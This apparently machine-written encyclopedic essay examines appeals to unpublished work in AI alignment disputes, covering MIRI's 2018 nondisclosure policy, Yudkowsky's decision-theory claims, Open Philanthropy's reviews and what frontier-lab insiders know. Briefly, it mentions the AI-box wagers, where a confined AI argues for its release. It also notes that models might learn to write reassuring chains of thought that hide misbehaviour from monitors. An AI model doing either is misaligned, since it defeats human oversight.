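# Appeals to unpublished arguments and results in disputes over AI alignment

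## What an appeal to unpublished work is

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals that their developers intend. Researchers disagree about how hard this is, and some of the material behind their opinions is private. Suppose a professor of machine learning writes on a public forum that current training methods will keep future AI systems honest, and that nobody has shown otherwise. An employee of an AI company replies, "We've tested this internally and it doesn't hold up. I can't share the results." The professor has been told the claim is wrong but can't examine the results behind the reply.

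That reply is an appeal to unpublished work because it answers a criticism by pointing to an argument or result that the critic cannot see. The employee may well be right, but neither the professor nor anyone else on the forum can tell from the reply whether it rests on a decisive experiment or a hunch.

### Insiders and outside critics

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small American non-profit that took up alignment long before most universities did. Until 2013 it was called the Singularity Institute, or SIAI. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) introduces it as a research institute for the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can reason across as many subjects as a person can). MIRI's best-known researcher is its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Much of its technical work is mathematical and conceptual, and since 2018 its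 policy has been to keep most new results internal.

The frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They publish some of their research and sell access to many of their models, but they keep much of their training process private. Their staff also often see how a new model behaves before anyone else does.

The outside critics have less in common. Many are academics, such as Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there when the two wrote *About us*. Others are public commentators, such as the author Gary Marcus, who told TIME for *Is AI Progress Slowing Down* that he had warned since 2022 that progress could hit a wall. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor (2024) give the insiders' standard line as "if only you know what we know", but do not name anyone who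 said it.

"Insider" here means a person with access to the particular material in dispute, and "outside critic" means a person who disputes a claim in public without that access. Neither term describes how friendly someone is with the organisation. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute and was still one of its advisers when he wrote one of the better-known criticisms of it in 2010, but he was an outsider to its reasoning. Lab employees are outsiders to rival labs and partly to their own. Buck Shlegeris points out in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that these companies compartmentalise information, so their employees don't have access to all of it.

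### Arguments and results

The employee in the invented exchange is holding back an unpublished result, which is a measurement, experiment or proof that only people with access to the data, the model or the text can check. If the employee had instead replied, "We've thought this through, and the method fails for reasons we haven't written up", they would have been holding back an unpublished argument, which is reasoning that a reader could judge without special data or equipment if it were written down.

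The difference between an argument and a result matters once the employee agrees to publish. The professor can work through an argument in an evening, and the employee's honesty then hardly matters. With a write-up of an experiment, the professor still has to trust that somebody ran it as described and did not leave out the runs that went the other way. To remove the need for that trust, the lab would have to release the data and perhaps the model, which is much more to ask of a company than a few pages of prose. An unpublished proof counts as a result, since outsiders have only a report that it exists, but once it is published, anyone with enough mathematics can check it as they would an argument.

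### Four reasons for not publishing

Insiders keep material private for different reasons, and a critic should want to know which one applies.

Some of the unpublished work is unfinished. Nate Soares (2018), explaining why MIRI had decided to publish less, compared its current research to the journals of the physicist Michael Faraday, which few scientists needed to read once James Clerk Maxwell had distilled them into equations. A critic can ask how much of the disputed conclusion already holds without the missing parts. An incomplete argument can be an excellent reason to keep working on it, but it is a poorer reason to tell someone else that they are wrong.

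Other reasoning is complete in its holders' heads, or they believe it is, but nobody has written it down. This was Goertzel's complaint in the 2010 essay, which IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies) republished. His target was what he called the "Scary Idea": that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably bring about the end of the human race. Goertzel said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related topics and had found no clear logical argument for it anywhere. So he built one. His version had four premises:

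- a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans;
- human values are complex and fragile, so that a machine with roughly human values could soon drift away from them;
- an AGI past a certain level is fairly likely to improve itself very fast, with little hope of anyone stopping it;
- such a takeoff, unless it starts from a provably friendly design, will probably produce a system with no respect for humans' right to exist.

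Goertzel granted that the conclusion followed from the premises. He found the first premise reasonably plausible and agreed much less with the rest. But when a critic has to write out his opponent's argument before answering it, the opponent can always say he answered the wrong one. The critic needs to ask whether the insider can list the premises, and whether the insider's colleagues, asked separately, would list the same ones.

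An insider may also withhold something as an infohazard, which is true information whose spread could cause harm, for example by helping others build dangerous AI sooner. A mistaken idea is not much use to anyone trying to build powerful AI, so an insider who calls a finding too dangerous to publish is also asking the critic to accept that it is correct. Soares made the more careful claim that insights about alignment might lead to more capable AI, and that caution favours delay because it is very hard to predict which ones will. He allowed that the fear can turn out to be excessive. He quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who recalled that the institute had "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction was safe to release. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and Salamon noted that it involved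 no practical engineering. A critic can usefully ask which part of a withheld finding is dangerous and whether the disputed conclusion depends on that part. Often the critic wants to know only that a method fails, and does not need the details of a better one.

Some work stays unpublished because it is a commercial secret. Shlegeris's main example is character training, the part of training that shapes a model's personality and values. The public knows very little about how the frontier labs do it, though it bears directly on whether the models are safe. He also mentions that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of data it trains on, before DeepMind published them. When a claim rests on a commercial secret, a critic should ask what the company gains if people believe the claim in the meantime, and when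 the secret will lose its value. Sometimes that happens soon. By Shlegeris's count, OpenAI kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for ten months. A critic who writes down the claim and the date may be able to settle the matter by waiting.

These reasons can overlap, and there is nothing suspicious in giving several at once. Soares gave the first three together: the ideas were half-formed, writing them up would take time from research, and some of them might prove dangerous. But the reasons differ on when the work should appear. Unfinished work should appear once it matures, unwritten work should appear once somebody spends a few weeks writing it up, and a real infohazard may never appear. If an insider does not say which reason applies, the critic cannot tell when to start counting the lack of publication against the claim. Even a good reason for secrecy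 explains only why the critic cannot see the evidence, and does not make the claim more likely to be true.

### When part of the evidence is public

Unlike the reply in the invented exchange, many claims by labs have some public support. Shlegeris notes that when Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from release, it still published evaluation results a month after it had begun using the model internally. Readers can't rerun the tests behind such results, but they can see which tests Anthropic chose, compare the scores with those of other models, and check the company's numbers if the model or a closely related one later becomes available. "We've tested this internally" allows none of this, because it is too vague for any particular result to contradict it.

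A published figure can omit information that readers need to interpret it. OpenAI promoted o1 with a graph of its performance on AIME, a mathematics benchmark, as the model spent more computation on its answers. As Narayanan and colleagues observed, the horizontal axis had no labels, so readers could not see how much computation each score had taken. Outside researchers who tried to reconstruct the graph concluded that it probably stopped at around 2,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes), and that o1 did not think for longer even when they asked it to. They needed access to o1 to find this out, because the graph alone did not show it.

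### Evidence for one person and evidence for everyone

A bare appeal is still rational evidence, which Yudkowsky distinguished from scientific evidence in a 2007 essay about reasoning in general. *Rational Evidence*, a later piece by Yudkowsky, Nesov and Pace, defines rational evidence as any observation whose likelihood differs depending on whether the hypothesis is true. For evidence to be scientific, other people must also be able to check it by repeating the experiment.

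Yudkowsky's example is a police commissioner who tells a friend, in strict confidence, the name of the city's crime boss. The friend would be foolish to insult the man, but a court would also be wrong to imprison him on the commissioner's word, because a court that accepted such statements as proof would in time convict more innocent people and fewer crime bosses. Scientists likewise insist on public and reproducible evidence because they want a pool of especially reliable beliefs, according to the summary in *Seq Rerun Scientific Evidence Legal Evidence*. Yudkowsky called this rule a pragmatic choice and held that evidence it excludes can still be good grounds for one person's belief.

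So the weight the insider's reply deserves can depend on the reader. If the professor has known the employee for ten years and has never caught him exaggerating, the professor might reasonably become less confident in current training methods. But he could not report the reply as a finding in a paper, and a stranger on the forum has much less reason to change his mind. Some disputes over these appeals come from confusing what can reasonably persuade one reader with what can settle a question for the field. The insider thinks the critic is calling his word worthless, when the critic may mean only that it cannot settle the question.

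### Why a hidden argument arrives as testimony

Yudkowsky's essay "Argument Screens Off Authority", which *Seq Rerun Argument Screens Off Authority* dates to 14 December 2007, is about how much an expert's authority should count once the listener has heard the argument. He imagines a listener, Arthur, who hears surprising claims about rocks from a famous geologist and from a teenage delinquent. Based on their word alone, Arthur gives the geologist's claim a probability of 90% and the teenager's 10%. Then both present full technical cases that are equally good, and the references check out. If Arthur can follow the technicalities, the geologist should now have little or no advantage. But if one speaker has a good argument and another a bad one, learning that they have the same credentials does not make the bad argument any stronger.

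The explanation lies in a chain of causes. The truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and good arguments lead experts to believe it. An observer who sees only the last link, the expert's belief, can reason backwards to the truth. Once he sees the middle link, the last one has nothing more to tell him. Yudkowsky illustrates the arithmetic with a lawn sprinkler. When the sprinkler is on, the pavement is slippery with probability 90%. The sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, so someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 0.10 × 0.90, or 9%. Someone who knows that it is night and that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, exactly as if he had never heard about the night. In the same way:

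P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

Once we know the argument, learning that the expert believes it doesn't change the probability that the claim is true. Probability theorists say that the argument screens off the expert's belief.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that this is never quite exact in practice. An expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument omits, and judging a step of the argument can take intuition trained by thirty years in the field. A reader who cannot follow the argument at all still has to trust the speaker.

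As long as an argument stays hidden, critics have only the insider's word for it. They have to judge the insider's competence, past record and incentives because they can't judge the argument itself. This is one reason such disputes turn personal so quickly. Secrecy does the most harm with the critics best able to follow the argument, since they could have assessed it without relying on the insider's authority at all.

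### Private work without an appeal

Private work becomes an appeal only when somebody offers it as a reason to believe a disputed claim. Soares was careful about this when he set out MIRI's policy. He said that he was conveying "what I believe, but not necessarily why", and that he was not offering an argument that should persuade any rational reader to adopt the same strategy. He guessed that most people outside MIRI would see no practical interest in its new research. He did not ask readers to take the hidden research as proof of anything, though a critic can still call the policy unwise.

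Another passage in the same post comes closer to an appeal to unpublished work. Soares wrote that MIRI was encouraged by unexpected connections between its lines of research. As an example, he said he had stumbled across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem. (The problem is, roughly, how a reasoning system could justify trusting a successor that reasons as it does.) He added in a note that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." The unpublished result serves as a reason to think well of the programme, but Soares was writing for possible recruits and other followers of MIRI's work, and no critic had challenged him on the point. The passage would have been an appeal to unpublished work if he had written it in answer to someone who doubted that the programme was making progress.

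## MIRI's case for keeping its reasoning private

In November 2018, Nate Soares announced a MIRI policy called "nondisclosed-by-default". Under this policy, most of what MIRI's researchers discover stays inside the institute unless someone decides to release it, usually because they expect a specific safety benefit. Among other work, the policy covered a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training AI models by gradually adjusting their internal numbers to reduce errors. MIRI wanted a method that would produce systems people could understand and steer. Soares described such aims in general terms and said the technical details would not be released anytime soon.

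His case depends on his view that MIRI produces what he calls deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gives the example of infinity, which confused him at ten, as it had confused the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he could think about it clearly, though he was a lesser mathematician than they were, because Georg Cantor and others had worked out the right concepts since 1700. Clear concepts take a long time to find, but people can then pass them on quickly.

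### The five reasons

Soares thought AGI was a likely cause of existential catastrophe, and he urgently wanted researchers to have the concepts needed to make it safe before it was built. He expected the work to be sequential, because some confusions can't be resolved until others have been, and he took the history of science to show that small groups usually do this kind of work. He therefore thought MIRI should work on the problem directly and leave influencing the wider field to others.

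Soares also thought that MIRI's half-formed ideas were of little use to anyone else, and compared them to Faraday's journals. Faraday needed hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams to convey the intuition behind his discoveries, which Maxwell reduced to a few lines. Soares placed MIRI at Faraday's stage, and argued that a Faraday who expects his ideas to be distilled one day doesn't need to promote his journal. He was also discouraged because machine learning researchers were not using logical induction, and people who had read MIRI's papers often badly misunderstood what the research was for.

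The comparison with Faraday partly undercuts the case for privacy, because by Soares's own account Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday. If Faraday had kept his notes private, only someone with access to them could have distilled them. Soares did invite outside researchers working on the same confusions to get in touch or join MIRI, and he kept the option of sharing findings with selected groups. But this works only if MIRI can recognise in advance who could build on its work, or if that person already knows the work is worth asking for.

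Explaining ideas also takes time that researchers could spend developing new ones. Soares believed that MIRI would reach the important insights sooner if its researchers did not feel pressure to justify their intuitions to a wide audience. He encouraged them to work on whatever they found most compelling, whether or not it was easy to defend.

He is most careful when discussing the worry about speeding up AI capabilities. He asks what kind of thing a successful theory of alignment would be, and gives two possibilities.

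MIRI's insights might resemble interval arithmetic. An ordinary computer calculation returns a single, slightly rounded number. Interval arithmetic keeps track of a lower and an upper bound, so the square root of a number between 3.9 and 4.1 comes out as a number between 1.97 and 2.03. Its only use is to guarantee that the error is no larger than the user assumed, and it doesn't make any calculation faster. Soares says that if MIRI's insights are like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

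MIRI's insights might instead resemble probability theory. Probability theory was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though it can't sort pictures of cats by itself and engineers can build a program to do so while giving the theory little thought. If MIRI's insights are like that, publishing them could bring dangerous AI closer. It may take five or ten years for later ideas to show which kind of insight MIRI has, so Soares was prepared to delay release for a very long time.

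MIRI's concerns that its insights could do harm and that writing them up takes time apply most strongly to different futures. If AGI is close, speed matters most, and MIRI's theories have little time to influence how anyone builds it. If AGI is decades away, a stray insight has plenty of time to do harm, but MIRI also has time to write up its work. Soares made part of this point when he said that the danger matters less if AGI is near, and that he would not commit to a course that was safe only in that case. Someone unsure of the date can reasonably give some weight to both reasons, but not full weight to both.

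MIRI's remaining reason is that privacy helps its researchers think. Soares reports that many at MIRI, himself included, shied away from ideas whose effects on AI capabilities they had not yet examined. MIRI tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone understood that no idea would be shared outside without a long bureaucratic process and the active support of everyone present. Researchers said they could think more freely and brainstorm more widely. The new policy let them tell colleagues an idea first and consider later whether it was safe to make public.

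Soares supports this last reason with an observation that is itself private. He does not say how many researchers or sessions it covers, and the reports describe how the thinking felt, not the quality of the ideas. A group that never has to defend its ideas to strangers would probably report the same freedom even if the ideas were bad.

### The costs he concedes

Soares expected the policy to have considerable drawbacks. MIRI would have a harder time attracting and judging new researchers. Other alignment researchers would lose insights that could have sped up their work, and MIRI would get less scientific feedback from visitors and from researchers elsewhere. Donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support. Secrecy would also create social and logistical burdens. MIRI planned to work on the recruitment problem, and Soares was not very worried about slowing other researchers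 down. He wrote that MIRI would probably bear the other drawbacks in full. These drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted such a policy years earlier. It could accept them in 2018 because it needed money less urgently and no longer saw outreach as its strength.

The loss of feedback also makes MIRI's private results somewhat less reliable than the same work would have been in public. Under the policy, fewer people can try to refute a result, and those who can mostly share MIRI's view of the problem. An outsider who hears that MIRI has privately established something therefore has reason to ask who tried to refute it.

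### The reception in November 2018

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, published on 28 November, called MIRI the first organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings and its policy the most extreme reaction so far to worries about openness. The claim that MIRI was first needs some qualification, because AI researchers already withheld some results, usually to protect intellectual property, as *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had observed that February. That report raised the question of whether they should also delay or withhold some findings for security reasons, and recommended that any such change happen transparently. MIRI did at least announce its policy and explain it at length.

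Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that it seemed useful for an AI research organisation to have chosen to keep research private, "if only so that it generates data for the community" about the consequences. OpenAI's charter already said that the organisation expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns, and Clark thought it was worth debating when research should be kept private. He welcomed MIRI's policy as an experiment, but his comment gives no support to any particular MIRI finding.

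### How MIRI's researchers have answered critics

Yudkowsky had asked outsiders to take private material on trust long before 2018. In his AI-box wagers of 2002, he played a confined AI trying to talk another person into releasing it, and he withheld the transcripts.

A better-documented case is Yudkowsky's essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, which *Seq Rerun Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* dates to 31 January 2008. In Newcomb's problem, Omega, a being that predicts people extremely well, sets out two boxes. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1 million if Omega predicted that the player would take only box B, and nothing otherwise. Omega leaves before the player chooses. Causal decision theory, which Yudkowsky described as the dominant view, recommends taking both boxes because the choice can no longer change what is in box B. Yudkowsky favoured taking only box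 B because the people who do that get $1 million.

Yudkowsky knew the usual objection that verbal arguments for taking one box in Newcomb's problem are easy to find, but a coherent mathematical theory that recommends it without giving absurd advice elsewhere is not. He replied that he had worked out such a theory, that writing it up would take a small book, and that he had shelved it because he wrote so slowly. "Believe it or not, it's true," he added. He later called it a theory "which this margin is too small to contain", echoing Pierre de Fermat's note about a proof he never wrote down, and told the reader, "I shouldn't need to show this to you".

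That last remark sounds worse out of context than it was. Yudkowsky was arguing that a player can take box B and get rich whether or not anyone has an elegant theory of why that is rational. Any reader could judge that argument right away. He also granted that the essay was not a knockdown criticism of causal decision theory, and that such a criticism would need the actual book. But on the objection that nobody had a good theory, readers had only his word.

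By late August 2009 he had published a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. The cryptographer Wei Dai had asked why he had not mentioned the main idea earlier, which would have saved people a lot of time guessing. The idea is to choose as though you control the output of the abstract computation that you are running, wherever else that computation also runs. Yudkowsky's illustration is a pair of calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Anyone who sees 56,088 on the Martian display knows at once what the one on Venus shows, although no signal has passed between them, because both depend on the same piece of arithmetic. A player's choice and a good prediction of it are linked in much the same way. In symbols, the theory picks the action A that gives the largest value of

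Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of the universe)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and U(O) is how much the agent values each one. The arrow stands for "if this computation were to yield A, then O would happen".

Readers could not challenge Yudkowsky's theory in detail until the summary was out. One commenter then described a game in which the player submits a program to a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. The opposing programs run Yudkowsky's theory and assign an even chance to meeting a program like themselves or one that runs causal decision theory. They cooperate, because that gives them an expected score of 2.5, against 1 for betrayal. A player who submits a causal program betrays them and scores 6, while a player who submits a program running Yudkowsky's theory cooperates and scores 5. Yudkowsky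 replied that the game fell outside the class of problems he had claimed to solve, but he found it interesting and discussed it at length.

The summary left out a great deal, and Yudkowsky closed it by telling readers of his earlier essays on quantum mechanics that they could "extrapolate from past experience that I'm not bluffing". He was not bluffing, as his paper *Timeless Decision Theory*, which was out by the end of September 2010, set out the theory at length. The full account may well have needed a book, as he had said, but its core fitted into one post, which he could have written nineteen months earlier.

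The fullest record of MIRI answering academics comes from 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, assessed its research. MIRI submitted five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers took part, and Open Philanthropy commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Overall the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though the outside reviewer of one paper, on theorem-proving software, thought it was impressive. From the advisers' discussion, Open Philanthropy got the impression that an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce about the same total in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

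In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied to 24 excerpts from the reviews. In most of his replies he agreed with the reviewer, corrected a misreading or pointed to something anyone could look up. One reviewer asked why MIRI had not used a standard forecasting method that gives more weight to whichever experts have done best so far. Soares answered that the paper contained an example designed to make that method fail, and sketched how to check it. The same reviewer found gaps in a proof and wrote that the results could not be confirmed as valid, though the proof could probably be repaired with considerable effort. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax" and cited clarifications that his colleague Jessica Taylor had posted publicly.

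One of Soares's answers does appeal to unpublished work. MIRI was studying how a system that reasons by proof could trust its own successors, given the limits that Gödel's theorems place on such reasoning. A reviewer suggested that it would be easier to give the system a modular structure and let it improve some of its parts, as long as they kept certain fairly weak properties. Soares replied that MIRI had "tried a modular approach, and quickly found that it doesn't help". He gave no reference and did not say what went wrong. If the idea failed quickly, a paragraph would probably have been enough to show why, and the reviewer was well placed to judge the explanation.

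The deeper disagreement was over whether MIRI's research problems mattered for real AI systems. Soares did offer some arguments here, for example that if a method fails in its ideal form, a rough approximation to it will probably not work well either. For much of the rest he promised blog posts, and explained that "inchoate mathematical intuitions" are very hard to convey to another person. He hoped these intuitions would become easier to judge as MIRI built up a record of solving such problems, or failing to, and he did not tell the reviewers to defer to them.

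Soares also wrote down what he expected before the reviews came in. For the paper with the lax proof, he gave an external reviewer an 8% chance of calling it good, 57% of "meh" and 35% of bad. He wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the paper's result incorrect, apart from typos, but the reviewer's complaint about the proof came close to that. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. Saying so in advance is much better than saying it afterwards. But if the prediction was right, outsiders could learn little about MIRI's progress from the reviews, which were the best test anyone had arranged.

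One of the five results was logical induction, which MIRI considered more impressive than its older work. No outside reviewer saw it, because nobody had written it up and MIRI had asked for confidentiality. Two of Open Philanthropy's own people, Daniel Dewey and Paul Christiano, heard it in person and reviewed it. Open Philanthropy said it would remain substantially uncertain about MIRI's opinion of the result until it could examine a write-up. After publication, an outstanding machine learning researcher reviewed the work very favourably. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives that review as a main reason for a new grant of $3.75 million, though Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research, based on the balance of its advisers' views.

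A critic can also find reasons missing when nobody claims to be withholding them. In 2018 the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published his referee's report on a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares as *On Functional Decision Theory*. Functional decision theory, a successor to timeless decision theory, tells an agent to consider what would happen if the theory itself recommended a given act. What the theory recommends is a mathematical fact, so to consider any other recommendation the agent has to suppose that a mathematical falsehood is true. Schwarz objected that there is no good account of how to do this. By the ordinary rules of mathematics everything follows from a falsehood, so if the theory recommended taking both boxes, box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares had named this as the main open question for their theory, so they were not claiming to have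 an unpublished answer. Schwarz also questioned their assumption that the agent is certain it follows the theory, writing, "I guess there is a reason for this assumption, but they don't tell us."

These exchanges are too few to show how often MIRI's researchers appeal to private reasons. Soares rarely did so in the largest exchange, the 2016 reviews.

### When silence is justified, and when belief is

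All five of Soares's reasons can justify silence, to different degrees. Haste and the effort of writing up ideas excuse MIRI from writing papers, but they are weak excuses for omitting a paragraph of explanation when an insider is already replying to a critic's precise question. Researchers can speak more freely in private, which is a reason to let them talk there first but has little to do with what they publish a year later. The worry about advancing AI capabilities can justify silence for much longer, but only about ideas that might really help someone build more powerful AI.

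*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a narrower right to secrecy. It would let alignment researchers withhold an implementation but not the evidence for a claim, much as drug companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial protocols and data on side effects. Its requirements would be light for exploratory work and strictest for claims that will guide decisions about deployment or governance, so MIRI could keep its half-formed ideas private until somebody wanted to base such a decision on them. The drug comparison suits experiments better than arguments, however. A company can report a trial without revealing how it makes the drug, but when a claim rests on an argument, the argument is the evidence, and MIRI may have no way to publish the evidence while keeping the argument private.

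None of the five is a reason to believe what MIRI has not published. The fact that an idea is half-formed even counts against believing it, and Soares comes close to saying so. He writes that in 1998, people who worried about advanced AI could not yet state their case coherently, and that respectable scientists, who can recognize nonsense, could tell, "correctly!", that the concepts were still confused. If those scientists were right not to be persuaded then, critics in 2018 could hardly be wrong to wait for MIRI's newer ideas to become coherent too. Secrecy is not a sign that an idea is good either, because a policy of keeping most results private by default withholds both sound and mistaken ones.

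Soares wrote that he was conveying what he believed "but not necessarily why", so he was not asking readers to take his word for it. But other people can cite the research without that caveat. Suppose a supporter tells a donor who doubts MIRI's progress that Soares has solved the original tiling agents problem. Soares mentioned that result to explain why he was excited, but the supporter is using it to win an argument. If the supporter has not seen the proof, he adds only his own trust in Soares. A MIRI colleague who has seen it adds more, and more still if she checked it herself. On whether the research programme is promising, her agreement counts for less than an independent expert's would. A note to the 2018 post says that several MIRI staff wrote it and developed its ideas together, so their conclusions were not independent.

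## The case for trusting people who have seen a lab's internal results

MIRI mostly withholds arguments, which a capable critic might reconstruct independently. The frontier labs mostly withhold results, and an outsider can't deduce how an unreleased model behaved in a test. When a lab employee cites such a test against a critic, the case for believing the employee is that only the employee has seen the result.

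### What lab staff can see

Lab staff use models before the public does. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it finished pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, writes that it would have been nice to know that GPT-4 was qualitatively more intelligent than one might have expected. A critic who argued during those months that language models had stopped improving would have been disagreeing with people who had already used a more capable one.

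Staff also see the training runs that disappoint. Labs tend to release the models that turn out well, so outsiders judge progress mostly from the successes. In late 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. Narayanan and colleagues saw no reason to doubt that many labs had trained larger models without releasing them, but they could only list possible explanations. The training might have failed for technical reasons, such as the difficulty of running it across several data centres. Or the larger model might have been little better than GPT-4, so the lab either shelved it or spent a long time trying to improve it. A disappointing model is some evidence that larger models won't keep getting better, but a technical failure is little evidence either way. Someone who had worked on the run would have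 known which had happened.

Shlegeris thinks the most important inside information is how labs train models to be safe, what goes wrong and what they do about it. His central example is character training, and he thinks it might also matter how labs combine safety training with the training that makes models more capable. He ranks technical matters lower, but among them he wishes he knew more about how labs train reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Researchers read the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. But labs also train the model to give answers that look good, and this could teach it to write reassuring thoughts as well. An outsider therefore needs to know how the lab trained the model before taking much comfort from a chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour.

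In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies possess "substantial non-public information" about the abilities and limits of their systems, the adequacy of their protective measures and the risks of different kinds of harm. They added that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, four of them while still working at OpenAI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

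The letter is good evidence that insiders have information outsiders lack. But the signatories disclosed none of that information and did not claim that it would settle any particular dispute, so a lab employee can't cite the letter to show that his own unpublished result is sound.

### How far ahead insiders are

Shlegeris has tried to estimate the advantage. He compares having a crystal ball that shows him everything he would know n months in the future with having a job at a frontier lab and the private information that employees normally get. He then asks what value of n would make him indifferent between the two, counting only information that helps in making AI go well. His median guess is 2.5 months.

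The number is one researcher's judgement, which he reached by considering safety work, model capabilities and technical advances in turn. He says it is similar to the median view of the lab staff he has asked, but he does not say how many he asked, and he would like someone to do a proper survey. He is also unusually well informed for an outsider, because he talks to lab researchers all the time and they sometimes tell him things that seem like leaks. A professor who knows nobody at a lab would probably learn much more from the same job.

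An average like this can mislead in a particular dispute. OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, from November 2023, by which time the work existed under the name Q*, to September 2024. Suppose a critic had argued in spring 2024 that language models would gain little from thinking for longer. An OpenAI employee on the project could have known that the critic was wrong, but the critic would have had to wait until September to find out. On many other questions that spring, the same employee may have known little more than outsiders who followed the rumours.

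Lab insiders get surprised too. According to Shlegeris, the success of ChatGPT seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who worked on it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was much better than most employees of American labs seem to have expected. He also thinks secrets about algorithms and model architecture have mattered least for safety. Models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) are not far behind closed ones, and most of what researchers know about misalignment does not depend on such details. An employee who says he knows how the lab's model behaved in a safety test therefore has a better claim to special knowledge than one who hints at a secret architecture.

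Shlegeris expects the advantage to shrink for a while and then grow, perhaps by a lot. Competition now pushes labs to release their models soon after training them. But if one lab's AI systems start speeding up its own research, that lab may pull ahead of its rivals and feel less pressure to release anything. It would then keep its best models inside, where they would help build the next ones, while the public saw older or weaker products. Labs may also sell more finished applications, which reveal less about the underlying model, and outsiders might stop hearing the gossip they rely on. Each month of delay would also matter more. If research went twice as fast, a 2.5-month lead would contain five months of progress at the old pace.

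Regulation could work against this. California's SB-53 already requires companies to report every three months to the state's Office of Emergency Services on the risks of models they use internally. Shlegeris considers this a weak form of transparency and fears that companies will be most secretive when information matters most.

### When a few months matter

In December 2024, Narayanan and colleagues arrived at nearly the same figure but drew the opposite conclusion. They estimated the insiders' advantage as "at most a few months", because many companies are close to the state of the art and some openly share models, data and scientific insights. They called this minor in the context of a three-year forecast, and 2.5 months is only about 7% of three years. They also argued that insiders have no great advantage in technical expertise, because academia has just as much and extrapolating a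 trend requires little expertise.

Narayanan and colleagues were criticizing a forecast by industry leaders, who had given assurances that models would keep improving for a few more years as companies made them larger. Many insiders then changed what they were saying within about a month. Narayanan and colleagues concluded that insiders were guessing like everyone else, and they urged journalists and policymakers to stop deferring to insiders' predictions about the future of technology, especially its effects on society.

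This is a good reason to discount what a lab employee expects to happen in 2029. It is a much weaker reason to doubt an employee who reports the result of a test last week, because he is describing something he saw. The episode also gives some support to the insiders' case. If labs already had disappointing models while their leaders were promising more progress from scale, then insiders knew something important that the leaders did not disclose. That would be a reason to distrust executives, but it would also mean that the hidden information was worth having.

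Narayanan and colleagues made a harsher claim about safety, writing that when whistleblowers finally came forward, they turned out to be relying mostly on the same kind of speculation as everyone else. In a footnote, they limit this claim to substantive knowledge about the safety of models and systems, and acknowledge that whistleblowers did reveal new facts about safety-related processes at OpenAI. This exception is large, because outsiders who must take a company's safety tests on trust have good reason to care how it runs them.

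The *Right to Warn* letter had given a partial answer six months earlier. Hilton and colleagues wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies, and that some of them feared retaliation. People who aren't allowed to describe what they have seen will sound as though they are speculating, whether or not they have seen anything. This makes vagueness weaker evidence that a warning is baseless, but it doesn't show that the warnings were well founded.

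Kristian Hammond, a professor of computer science at Northwestern University, complained that the letter concentrated on legal protections and neglected the substantial issues with AI. The signatories could reply that without those protections they could not safely discuss those issues. But they also accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, and that once an adequate confidential process existed, employees should first use it to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation. Much of the evidence would therefore have stayed private even if the labs had agreed to everything in the letter.

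Lab employees disagree about how much their inside knowledge matters. Shlegeris knows some who have moderately revised their opinion of the risk from misaligned AI because of what they learned about how their company trains its models. Others told him that the private information had not made a big difference to them. If he has described them fairly, the private information exists but has not settled the question even among people who have seen it.

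### Is AI speeding up AI research?

One dispute in 2026 was about how much AI was accelerating AI development. It depended almost entirely on what labs knew about themselves, because the best evidence was in their own records.

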